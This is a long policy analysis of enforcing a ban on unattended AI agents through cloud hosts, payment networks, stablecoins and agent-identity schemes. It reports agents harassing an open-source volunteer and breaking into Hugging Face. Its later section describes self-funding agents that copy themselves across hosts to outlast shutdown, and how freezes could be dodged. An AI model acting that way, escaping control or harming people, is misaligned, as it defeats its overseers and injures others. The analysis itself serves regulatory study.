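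On these numbers, a fine above $40,000 would deter a hobbyist only if they could pay it and believed the 1 per cent figure. Prison would be a heavier penalty for someone with no money, but it would look absurd if their agent had done nothing worse than offer a small improvement to a charting library. For hobbyists, raising the chance of identification is likely to work better than raising the penalty, and the companies they deal with hold most of the information needed to identify them.

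### When the deployer has the weights

A duty on deployers doesn't depend on where the model runs. The EU's high-risk duties apply to a hiring agent built on a downloaded Qwen model just as they do to one built on Claude, and California's rule makes no exception for private copies. But open weights can leave investigators with less evidence. If the matplotlib agent had run entirely on a model on someone's home computer, no model company would have had payment card details or a record of requests to hand over. Investigators would have had only the limited details held by GitHub and the email provider.

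If this cuts the chance of identifying the hobbyist from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the overall chance of being caught falls to 0.2 per cent. The fine needed to deter them then rises from $40,000 to $200,000. The insurer would gain much less by switching to open weights, because its former reviewers would still know they had been replaced, whichever model it used.

When a business runs a private copy of a model, the only full record of what the agent did may be the business's own log, which it has reason to destroy if it broke the ban. Tax authorities face a similar problem with cash businesses, and many countries respond by penalising the failure to keep records. A ban could do the same, so that an inspector who found an agent and no log wouldn't have to prove that nobody had been watching it, though inspectors would still have to locate the business first.

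## Can cloud and hosting providers stop unattended agents?

Hosting providers can help a regulator trace and stop an unattended agent that somebody has reported, but they can rarely find one themselves. An inspector looking for a business that runs such an agent could start with the company that rents it a server, which usually has a name and a payment card on file and can switch the server off in seconds. There are also far fewer hosts than deployers.

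### Checks designed for training runs

The best-developed plan for using hosts is modelled on laws against money laundering, which require banks to check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and report it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar know-your-customer (KYC) duty for companies that rent out AI chips. A host would add up the chip-hours each customer used, convert them into arithmetic operations and set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the host would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the home addresses and identity numbers of the company's ultimate owners. It would report high-risk customers to the government and cut off anyone who hadn't completed the checks.

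Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give hosts four roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*. As a securer, a host protects its customers' models from theft. As a record-keeper, it records how much computing each customer used, so that investigators can trace an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether they are running the kind of job they declared. As an enforcer, it slows or cuts off customers who break the rules. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that renting out chips gives a government more lasting control than selling them, because a host can restrict or shut off rented computing at any stage, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

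Both plans mainly cover the training of large models. Egan and Heim suggest a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4 and exclude the running of finished models. Heim and colleagues include very large deployments, but they focus on a few corporate customers and deliberately exempt small ones. A later proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), also uses KYC to restrict training.

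An agent uses far too little computing to trigger such a threshold. Running a model takes roughly

2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

operations. The heaviest workload considered earlier came to 3.7 billion tokens a month. On a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that is 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the agent would reach the threshold after more than 2,200 years. The pottery shop's agent, on a quiet 11.5 million tokens a month, would need over 700,000.

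### What a host can see

A large training run stands out because it occupies tens of thousands of AI chips, keeps them busy at a steady rate and exchanges little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that used data on processor activity to tell AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They caution that the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

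The pottery shop's scaffold does almost no computing of its own. It sends some text to a model, waits for the reply, sends an email and sits idle until the next wake-up, much like an ordinary mail program or a nightly backup. An approval step only adds another idle period while the server waits for the owner to click "yes". Whoever runs the model sees no difference in the computing either, since approval hardly changes what the model reads and writes.

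Goemans and colleagues consider having hosts watch for unusual patterns of model use. They think this could work for dangerous tasks that need a lot of computing, such as searching software for security flaws, though they doubt that even those would stand out for long. The shop's agent, by contrast, uses very little computing. On a quiet day it makes one request of about 8,000 tokens every half hour, while Anthropic's entry-level limits for paying customers allow 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, according to Ansari.

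Ansari's survey, *Beyond Training*, rates fifteen of its twenty controls as already commercially available, including account identification, usage records, rate limits and suspension. But none of its six monitoring methods records whether a human approved anything. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement of what major vendors document, although a second person rated seven of the controls and agreed exactly on five.

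The survey also rates how well each control would work against different deployers. It rates all seven enforcement controls as adequate against a deployer with few resources, such as a small shop, but none of the twenty controls as adequate against a state that runs its own servers. So a host or developer has the tools to stop the shop's agent if it knows which customer is running the agent.

Goemans and colleagues think monitoring is most promising when a host combines several signals. A warning about dangerous content together with a spike in computing use might justify opening a customer's logs, unless the customer is a verified user with a legitimate reason for the work. An agent that answers customer complaints by email would produce neither signal. Goemans and colleagues also say that nobody has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is commercially, technically or legally feasible.

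### One agent in three places

How much a host can do to stop an agent depends on which parts of the agent it hosts. Suppose the shop owner first puts the scaffold on a cheap rented server and connects it to a closed model. He or she then switches to an open-weight model on rented graphics processors, and finally moves everything to a gaming computer in the back room.

| | Cheap server, closed model | Rented graphics processors, open weights | Owner's computer, open weights |
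|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the customer? | Host and developer | Host | Internet provider |
| Who has billing records for the agent? | Host (server) and developer (tokens) | Host (processor-hours) | Nobody |
| Who besides the owner normally reads the model's input and output? | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can see that no human approves? | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Who can switch the agent off? | Owner, host or developer | Owner or host | Owner |

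On the cheap server, the host sees encrypted traffic going to the developer and to the shop's mailbox. It could in theory search the disk for an OpenClaw settings file with approval prompts turned off. But Heim and colleagues report that hosts typically can't inspect customers' code and data, by design, and a law requiring them to would expose every other customer's files too. Switching the agent off is easy, though the effect may not last. If the host closes the account, the owner can copy the scaffold and its text files to another host or a laptop within an hour. If the developer closes the account, the owner can switch to another model by changing the model's name in the scaffold.

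When a customer runs a model on rented graphics processors, the model's developer isn't involved. The host can measure power use and data traffic, and can probably tell that the model is answering requests rather than training. It can't identify the model without looking at the customer's files. Heim and colleagues therefore rate closing a particular account as highly feasible and acting against a particular model as currently impossible. A host could obey an order to cut off the pottery shop, but not one to stop everyone running Kimi K3.

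Few shops would choose this arrangement, because buying replies by the token from a company that runs the model for many customers is usually cheaper. That company handles the shop's text, just as the developer of a closed model would. Heim and colleagues exclude such ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider, but say the four roles could still be useful there.

Once the agent runs on a computer in the shop's back room, no hosting provider is involved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names this as a main weakness of relying on hosts' billing records, which don't cover computers that people own. The internet provider knows whose connection it is, but it sees mostly encrypted traffic, and disconnecting the shop would also cut off its card reader and phones.

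### Tracing an agent that someone has reported

Hosts are more useful after a complaint. Every device that contacts a website uses a numerical network address, and public registries show which company holds each block of addresses. Suppose an agent on a rented server floods a courier's site with bookings. The courier can look up the host and send it the address and the time of the bookings. The host can then check which customer was using the address, close the account and give the customer's name to a regulator.

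This works only if the records last long enough. Ansari found that, among companies that serve models, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google generally keeps them for 90, and that some OpenAI customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. A regulator that took two months to process a complaint might find OpenAI's logs gone. A ban could require hosts and model companies to keep a customer's name, network addresses and times of use for a year, but none of the text.

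The name also has to be real. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of what hosts now collect, and that websites already offer AI-made pictures of false identity documents. Proper checks would make the biggest difference to people like the hobbyist in the earlier example, who gains $500 a year from an unattended agent, spends $100 on evasion and has a 10 per cent chance that somebody detects the violation. Suppose checks at every host raised the chance of identification after that from 10 to 60 per cent. With a $20,000 fine, the condition for compliance becomes

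0.10 × 0.60 × $20,000 + $100 = $1,300 > $500

and the hobbyist complies. But a hobbyist who already owns a gaming computer could run the agent at home and connect through a service that hides the home's network address. At the 2 per cent chance of identification assumed earlier for a private copy, the sum falls to $140 and the agent keeps running. Someone who had to spend $1,000 a year on a computer would still be better off complying. Identity checks at hosts would therefore mostly deter people who don't already have the hardware.

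Checks could also stop an agent from renting servers for itself. Egan and Heim mention a model that behaves like a computer worm, looking for more computing power to copy itself. A host that accepted only real, legally recognised customers would reject its application. An owner could get around this by opening the account first and giving the agent the password.

### Companies that resell models

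A deployer can buy access to a model through a reseller instead of directly from the developer. OpenRouter, an American company, offers hundreds of models through a single account. If the pottery shop uses Claude through OpenRouter, Anthropic's customer is OpenRouter, and the shop's name and card details stay with OpenRouter. Unless the reseller passes on an identifier for each customer, the developer can cut off one shop only by asking the reseller for help or blocking all of the reseller's traffic.

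A reseller also makes it easier to get around one developer's ban, since the shop can switch to another company's model without opening a new account. But using a reseller can make an investigation simpler. If the matplotlib agent's requests had all gone through one reseller instead of to several model companies, the reseller would have had a record of every model the agent used, even if it didn't keep the text.

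BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes the customer checks that cloud providers run on AI developers from those that AI companies run on their users. A ban on unattended agents would depend much more on user checks, and resellers would have to run them too. Otherwise a deployer Anthropic had turned away could buy the same model from a reseller that asked only for an email address.

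### What American rules would catch

The US government came close to requiring identity checks on people who rent computing power. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make hosting providers verify their foreign customers, to combat hacking. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who used American providers to train powerful models. The department proposed a rule covering both requirements in January 2024.

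The Commerce Department had not finalized its January 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers when Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports, but Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks stayed in place.

The identity checks would have been more relevant to agents than the training reports, because the 2021 order applies to rented computing of every size. A host would have had to verify the identity of a foreign hobbyist renting a $5 server, while for American customers it would only have needed some way to tell that they weren't foreign. The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would not have covered a company that sold only a model's replies. It also did not require hosts to check what a customer's software did, so a verified foreign customer could have run an unattended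 agent without violating it.

Egan and Heim suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks on all customers and a full investigation of those above the training threshold. A ban on unattended agents would depend almost entirely on the light checks.

Export controls on chips now require some identity checks. Baker McKenzie reports that under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, the US government reviews applications to sell certain advanced chips to China case by case. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must describe how the recipient checks its own customers to keep military users from gaining remote access. They must also list intended remote users in China and several other countries.

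In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in guidance that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. But a Chinese laboratory could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

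The November rule could cover a data centre in Malaysia that rents thousands of Nvidia processors to a Chinese AI company. It would not cover a shop in Ohio or Shanghai that runs an agent on a cheap server, since neither shop uses a significant amount of computing.

Its effect on unattended agents is indirect. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centres entirely. Deployers would then wait longer for a better open-weight model, but they could keep using Kimi K3.

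### Privacy, cost and evasion

Goemans and colleagues report that critics think KYC for cloud services conflicts with other rules, such as privacy rules. Heim and colleagues answer that their plan concerns a small number of large companies, that data-protection law protects companies less strictly than people, and that a host can measure a training run from billing and technical data without reading customers' content. These are good answers for training, but many people who deploy agents are individuals or sole traders, and billing data can't show whether a human approved a refund. To check that, a host or developer would have to examine what customers send, which Ansari considers legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

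Cost raises the same difficulty. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with rules against financial crime in 2022, but they expect their own scheme to be cheap because few customers would cross the threshold. If an identity check cost a host $10, it would be negligible compared with the estimated $50 million cost of training a model the size of GPT-4, but it would equal two months' rent on a $5-a-month server. Large hosts could absorb this cost more easily than small ones, and Heim and colleagues worry that new duties would concentrate the market further.

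Hosts might also ignore the duty if nobody enforced it. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

In the same episode, customers learned to split large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, and a developer could likewise split a training run among hosts. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so with a threshold just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large hosts to stay below it. Coordinating a training run across that many would be slow and hard to hide. Agents don't need this coordination, so somebody with 1,000 of them could put ten with each of 100 hosts, and every agent would run as well as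 before.

The most technical objection is that confidential computing could hide a prohibited agent completely, because it runs programs in a sealed part of a processor where even the host can't read the data. But the same hardware can issue a signed statement identifying exactly which program it is running, without revealing the customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that developers will eventually use such statements to prove facts about their training runs. In principle, a shop could use one to prove that its server runs a certified scaffold with an approval step. If a developer required this statement before answering requests, it would no longer have to worry about one scaffold imitating another, which was Anthropic's problem with subscriptions.

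Google and Amazon already rent out servers of this kind, and Ansari estimates that a version covering the model itself is two or three years away. The signed statement would show that lines 7 to 9 of the loop were still in place, but not whether the "yes" came from the owner or from another program.

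## Can payment systems cut off unattended agents?

Payment firms can stop an agent from spending money, but they usually can't tell whether a human approved a payment. They still appeal to enforcers, partly because banks, unlike most hosting companies, already have know-your-customer (KYC) duties. Only two card networks, Visa and Mastercard, reach most shoppers in Western countries. An agent that rents a server or orders clay for the pottery shop also has to pay somebody, whichever model it uses.

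### How agents pay

The simplest method is for the agent to pay with the owner's card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) counts at least five parties to a card payment: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the seller's bank and the seller. When the shop's agent orders clay, the seller's bank asks the issuing bank, through the network, to authorise the payment. The issuing bank knows who the shop owner is. It can see the amount, the country and a code for the seller's line of business, and it can refuse. But an ordinary card payment looks the same whether the owner or a program typed in the number.

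*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that pays with a single-use virtual card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker, so that the seller can't link the purchase to a person, though the card issuer normally still can.

In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced payment schemes for AI agents. The agent gets a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder sets. Banks can then see that an agent is paying, if the owner uses the scheme instead of giving the agent the ordinary card number. The bank or the network can cancel the token without cancelling the card.

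Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, adds a signed record of what the user agreed to. Users who are present sign the final basket, while those who will be away sign conditions in advance, such as "up to ten bags of clay at under $40 each", and the agent buys later. The record can also show the bank whether the user was present, which is close to the information needed to enforce a ban. A legislature would still have to decide whether conditions signed on Monday count as approval of a purchase made on Thursday. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026.

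The fourth method, x402, needs no bank or card. The agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money. In practice these are nearly always USDC, each worth a dollar. The agent requests something from a website, such as a data file, and the site replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer from its wallet, which is essentially a secret key that controls some coins. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a public ledger, and the site sends the file.

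Anyone can create a crypto wallet without giving a name. But most people get their first stablecoins from an exchange, which usually has to verify their identity. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can also freeze USDC at any address, as it did in 2022 at Tornado Cash addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned.

| Payment method | Who is identified? | Who can refuse or freeze the payment? | Can they tell whether a human approved? |
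|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's card | The owner, by the issuing bank | Either bank, the network or the seller | No |
| Card-network agent scheme | The owner and the agent's provider | The same firms, which can also cancel the token | They know that an agent is paying |
| AP2 | The owner, if the payment is by card | Whoever handles the underlying payment | The record can state it |
| x402 with USDC | Possibly nobody, unless an exchange supplied the coins | The seller, the facilitator or Circle | No |

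The stablecoin route is concentrated too. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three facilitators handled 71 per cent of x402 volume, and that USDC made up 98.8 per cent of the dollar value on Ethereum-type blockchains. Anybody can set up a replacement facilitator, but Circle, which issues USDC, is harder to avoid because sellers overwhelmingly ask for its coin. However, Circle can freeze only addresses it knows about, and an owner who expects a freeze can move the coins to a new address in seconds.

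An order to block all stablecoin payments by agents would be unworkable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised the same way, including one made by a person.

So far the sums are tiny. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries the most of them, in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 85 per cent of them went from a wallet to itself, around a closed loop or between wallets that appeared to be linked. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a named service, though as much as $20.3 million might have been genuine. For now, a regulator interested in agents' spending would find far more of it on ordinary cards.

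### What happened to the sellers behind spam

The best evidence that payments can be a weak point comes from spam. In research published in 2011, McCoy and others tried to buy 120 products advertised in spam, including medicines, fake watches and pirated software, and used card records to identify the sellers' banks. The sellers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and replace a web address for about a dollar. But three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods, and opening a new account to accept cards took days or weeks.

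*Priceless* followed up by examining what happened when somebody targeted those accounts. Over two years, the researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales networks and traced the payments to 30 banks. Meanwhile, owners of the copied brands made their own test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a sales network after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

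| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No known complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 46% |
| Never succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks and did little to increase the share who stopped selling altogether. Changing banks was expensive, though. Banks often held back 10 per cent of a risky seller's revenue for months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

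McCoy and colleagues found a much bigger effect on pirated software, where one manufacturer targeted every network and then each new account the networks opened. Most of the networks shut down within weeks. Two survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left it with no grounds to complain. The online pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and they adapted. The share of their payments carrying a false business code rose from about 10 per cent to nearly half after Visa tightened its rules, and then to about 70 per cent. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers.

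Payment pressure has worked against other online crime. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that such pressure could limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

### What happened to offshore gambling

Brand owners and card networks cut off payments to spammers largely by agreement. For online gambling, the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 requires payment systems to have procedures to identify and block payments for unlawful bets, for instance by using codes in authorisation messages. It also bars gambling businesses from knowingly accepting such payments. A firm that blocks a lawful payment by mistake isn't liable if it reasonably believed the payment was illegal. The rule implementing the Act, published in the Federal Register as *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008),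 covers cards, cheques, wire transfers, money transmitters and the clearing system behind direct debits.

The law had an immediate effect on companies with a stock-market listing to protect. Congress faced an estimated 2,300 offshore sites. Three of the largest gambling companies, all listed in Britain, prepared to leave the U.S. market before the president had signed the bill (Mark, 2006, *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand*). Privately owned poker sites such as PokerStars and Full Tilt stayed and made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S.*

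In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes an indictment alleging that poker sites and their payment processors invented hundreds of online shops and disguised gamblers' deposits as purchases of jewellery and golf balls. When banks kept closing these accounts, the processors allegedly turned to small banks in financial trouble. One in Utah agreed to handle poker payments in return for a $10 million investment. Several of the defendants later pleaded guilty.

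Americans who wanted to play online poker could still do so four years after the law passed, and the United States was still the largest market in the world. Fiedler and Wilcke (2012), in *The Market for Online Poker*, put it at 1.43 million players and $973 million in operators' revenue for 2010, about 27 per cent of the world total. They give no comparable figure for 2006, so the market may have shrunk, or grown less than it would have without the law.

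Prosecution had a much more visible effect. The three sites charged in 2011 held over 70 per cent of the American market, according to the magazine Card Player, and all three cut off American players. The court had also restrained about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and the government had seized the sites' web addresses.

But illegal sportsbooks and gaming sites are "still prevalent", according to the FBI's *Great Odds, High Risk* (2025). Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* cites an industry estimate that illegal operators' share of sports betting revenue fell from 36 to 24 per cent in three years, even as the amount bet with them rose by about $20 billion. Legal betting grew quickly in those years, so little of the drop in share can be attributed to payment blocking. The figures are also uncertain. *Completely Made Up Numbers*, an article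 on GamblingHarm.org, notes that offshore sites don't share their data and that the legal industry uses such estimates in its lobbying.

### Could banks do the same to agents?

A similar law for agents would be harder to enforce in one way than the gambling law. A bank that suspects a shop of selling fake software can have somebody buy a copy, and it can expose a poker site posing as a jeweller by placing a $20 bet. But no test purchase would reveal that the pottery shop had marked its agent's payments "user present" when the owner was asleep.

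Subscriptions, payrolls and standing orders all go out without anyone approving each payment, so a lack of approval doesn't make a payment suspicious. A bank told to block unattended agents, and protected from liability for honest mistakes, might find it cheapest to turn away any small business whose payments looked automatic.

A bank could instead add an approval step by holding each payment until the owner confirms it on a phone. The EU already has a similar rule for many online payments, which requires payers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, although banks may exempt payments of up to €30. The rule doesn't cover refunds. If a ban extended it to them, the shop's agent could prepare forty refunds overnight but couldn't send any until the owner approved them in the morning.

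This check, like a bank's limit on refunds, would work whichever model the shop used. An owner who confirms forty refunds without reading them would still pass. The check would also catch much ordinary software that refunds customers by fixed rules. Requiring confirmation only for amounts over, say, $200 would burden businesses less, but then no one would have to confirm the $18 mug.

### An agent that pays its own way

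All of this assumes an owner with a bank account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that earns money and buys its own computing power, so it can keep running after its owner loses interest or disappears. The paper describes four levels, and at the first a human pays the bills. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on a particular host. At the third, it can start copies of itself elsewhere, and at the fourth, it also rewrites its own code and strategies as conditions change.

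The agent reaches the second level when

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + server + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose an agent earns $110 a month and spends $90: $72 on a cheap model, $5 on a server and $13 on everything else. If exchanges and payment firms refuse to serve it, it may have to use a middleman who takes a quarter of its income. That leaves $82.50, which is $7.50 less than its costs, so the agent eventually runs out of money even though nobody has found it or frozen its funds.

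Some of what an unattended agent would need to earn and spend money already exists. A program can control a cryptocurrency wallet, and Qu and colleagues point out that the model reseller OpenRouter and some cloud hosts accept cryptocurrency. They also cite one developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

Steady earnings are the weaker part. Qu and colleagues say that long jobs still go wrong when small errors add up, and that most agents with their own wallets have relied on one source of income, typically issuing a novelty coin. They also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have since improved so much that the figure is mainly of historical interest.

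A payment or exchange service could still intervene at several points. Websites that pay freelancers or bloggers usually want a name and a bank account. An exchange that turns cryptocurrency into dollars has to verify its customers' identities. Qu and colleagues are right that the blockchain's own rules give nobody a way to disable a wallet, but Circle can freeze the USDC inside it. The agent could instead hold bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, but it would then need sellers who accept bitcoin. A regulator could also require OpenRouter to identify customers who pay in cryptocurrency. An agent could get around several of these checks by paying a person to open accounts for it, but the authorities could then bring charges against that person.

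At the third level, the agent copies itself, which makes it harder to stop. It survives if it starts new copies faster than hosts and authorities shut them down. If each copy starts another every ten days on average but lasts only eight, the copies eventually die out. Freezing funds helps even when it misses most copies, because a new copy needs money for its first server.

Qu and colleagues seem right to argue that central control of this kind "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread itself across companies and countries. Making such agents rare and short of money would help a lot against spam or petty fraud, but it would help little if a single agent could do catastrophic damage.

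### Agents that don't need to pay

An agent can do many harmful things without paying for anything. The agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer used free accounts, and a bank could have stopped only its deployer's payments for the models and any rented server. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without buying anything. An agent can also flood a courier with fake bookings or post lies about a competitor without making a payment.

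Even those bills can disappear when the model's weights are public. If the pottery shop's owner runs a small model on a gaming computer, no model company or host charges the shop's card each month. The refunds go through the shop's own account, as they did when the owner sent them by hand, so the only change on the bank statement is a slightly larger electricity bill.

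## Can identity checks and websites keep unregistered agents out?

An agent that pays nobody still has to use other people's websites. The pottery shop's agent, for example, books collections on the courier's site and reads mail through the email provider's. A legislature could require such sites to refuse any agent that doesn't identify itself. Inspectors would then need to hunt less for hidden agents, because an agent without an identifier couldn't do much.

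Turning away unregistered agents lowers b, the benefit of breaking the ban, in the condition for compliance, pF + c > b. Suppose only agents with an approval step could get an identifier, and the courier, the suppliers and the online marketplaces all turned away agents without one. An unattended agent might then save the shop owner $1,200 a year instead of $6,000. Since pF + c was $2,500 with a hosted model and $1,400 with a gaming computer at home, the owner would comply in both cases. But this works only if an identifier can show that a human approves the agent's steps, and if sites can tell an agent from its owner.

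### How an agent identifier works

Browsers and other programs identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can send a false one. Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, replaces the string with a digital signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way the same year.

Suppose a company provides the pottery shop's agent. It generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a directory at its own web address. Whenever the agent contacts the courier's site, the software attaches something like this:

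```
site      = the courier's web address
directory = where to find the provider's public key
created   = 03:00:00
expires   = 03:01:00
key       = fingerprint of the public key
signature = sign(private key, all of the above)
```

The courier's site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a field or signed with a different key. Because the signature names the site and expires within a minute, a thief who copied it could do little with it. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, then looks up the provider on a list of admitted agents. The provider can revoke the identifier by removing the key from its directory, though sites with a saved copy may accept it a little longer. The site can also remove the provider from its own list.

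No authority issues these keys. Anyone with a web address can create a key pair, so the signature proves only that the request came from whoever controls that address. The signature doesn't identify the shop owner, and a provider may sign for all its customers with one key. If one customer's agent floods the courier with bookings, the courier may have to choose between complaining to the provider and blocking all of the provider's customers.

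*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more informative identifier, attached to each running instance of a system, even a single chat session. A site could use it to look up the system's safety certifications, its past incidents and whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues compare it to an aircraft identifier, which picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. They think identifiers are most warranted for systems that spend money or contact people, and that businesses dealing with agents could encourage adoption by asking for identifiers.

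*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the link between the agent and its owner. It extends the protocols behind "sign in with Google" buttons and uses three signed tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user authorised the agent, for what purpose and until when. The courier might see that the shop owner had allowed the agent to book collections under $30 until the end of the year. The owner could cancel the delegation without changing a password, and the courier would know who was responsible for a false booking.

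That would largely solve the attribution problem for agents that carry the tokens. But a delegation shows only that a human set limits, not that a human approved a particular step. The same is true of the conditions that an absent buyer signs under Google's payment protocol.

### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would create an official register of agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on July 21, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in the same day. But the bill is mainly about competition, and would stop large platforms from shutting out other companies' agents in favour of their own.

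The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes how registration could work. It would apply to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, which would include Amazon but not a regional courier. Users could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and change settings on these platforms on the same terms as the users themselves. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FTC could accept the provider's own declaration that it complied, and the FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate it. The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a shop owner who uses OpenClaw this way would have to register too.

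Registered agents would owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee:

- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising or profiling
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and never profit at the user's expense
- act with ordinary care and skill
- keep a real-time record of what they do
- pass their authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission.

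Users couldn't waive these duties, even by contract. The FTC could remove a provider that broke them, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The records would be less useful to an inspector, because the provider keeps them for the user, who can have them deleted.

Under the draft, a platform could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that didn't meet its privacy and security standards, but it would have to give the FTC and the provider its reasons and allow the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Platforms could also limit heavy use or charge for it. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of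 an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

Under the draft bill, a platform could not refuse a registered agent merely because nobody approved its purchases. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes agents as systems that make decisions "with minimal human oversight", so the bill would guarantee access for many unattended agents as long as someone had registered them. It would not ban unregistered agents either. Platforms could refuse them but would not have to, and a deployer whose agent stayed off the largest platforms wouldn't need to register it.

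Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone could yet check whether agents obey such duties. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) points out that a reliable record would have to show why an agent acted as well as what it did, and such explanations aren't available. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. She also worries about the FTC's independence, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire its commissioners. A register would give whoever controls the agency a say in which agents can do business on the country's largest sites.

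A plain list of who is responsible for each agent would avoid most of the auditing problem, because an inspector could fine an agent's owner without knowing why the agent sent a refund. The bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it.

### Making the other side check

The law article *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers what the law should do when an agent causes harm and nobody can tell which agent it was. A single agent may really be a group of copies running on several models, and it can split, merge or disappear. The article separates "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identification, which sorts the agents themselves into distinct, lasting units.

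Its solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, like an ordinary company. Along with registration, the proposal would require counterparties, meaning anyone who does business with an agent, to check that the agent is registered. If the pottery shop's agent ordered clay, the supplier would have to look up the agent before filling the order. Warner's bill does not require such checks.

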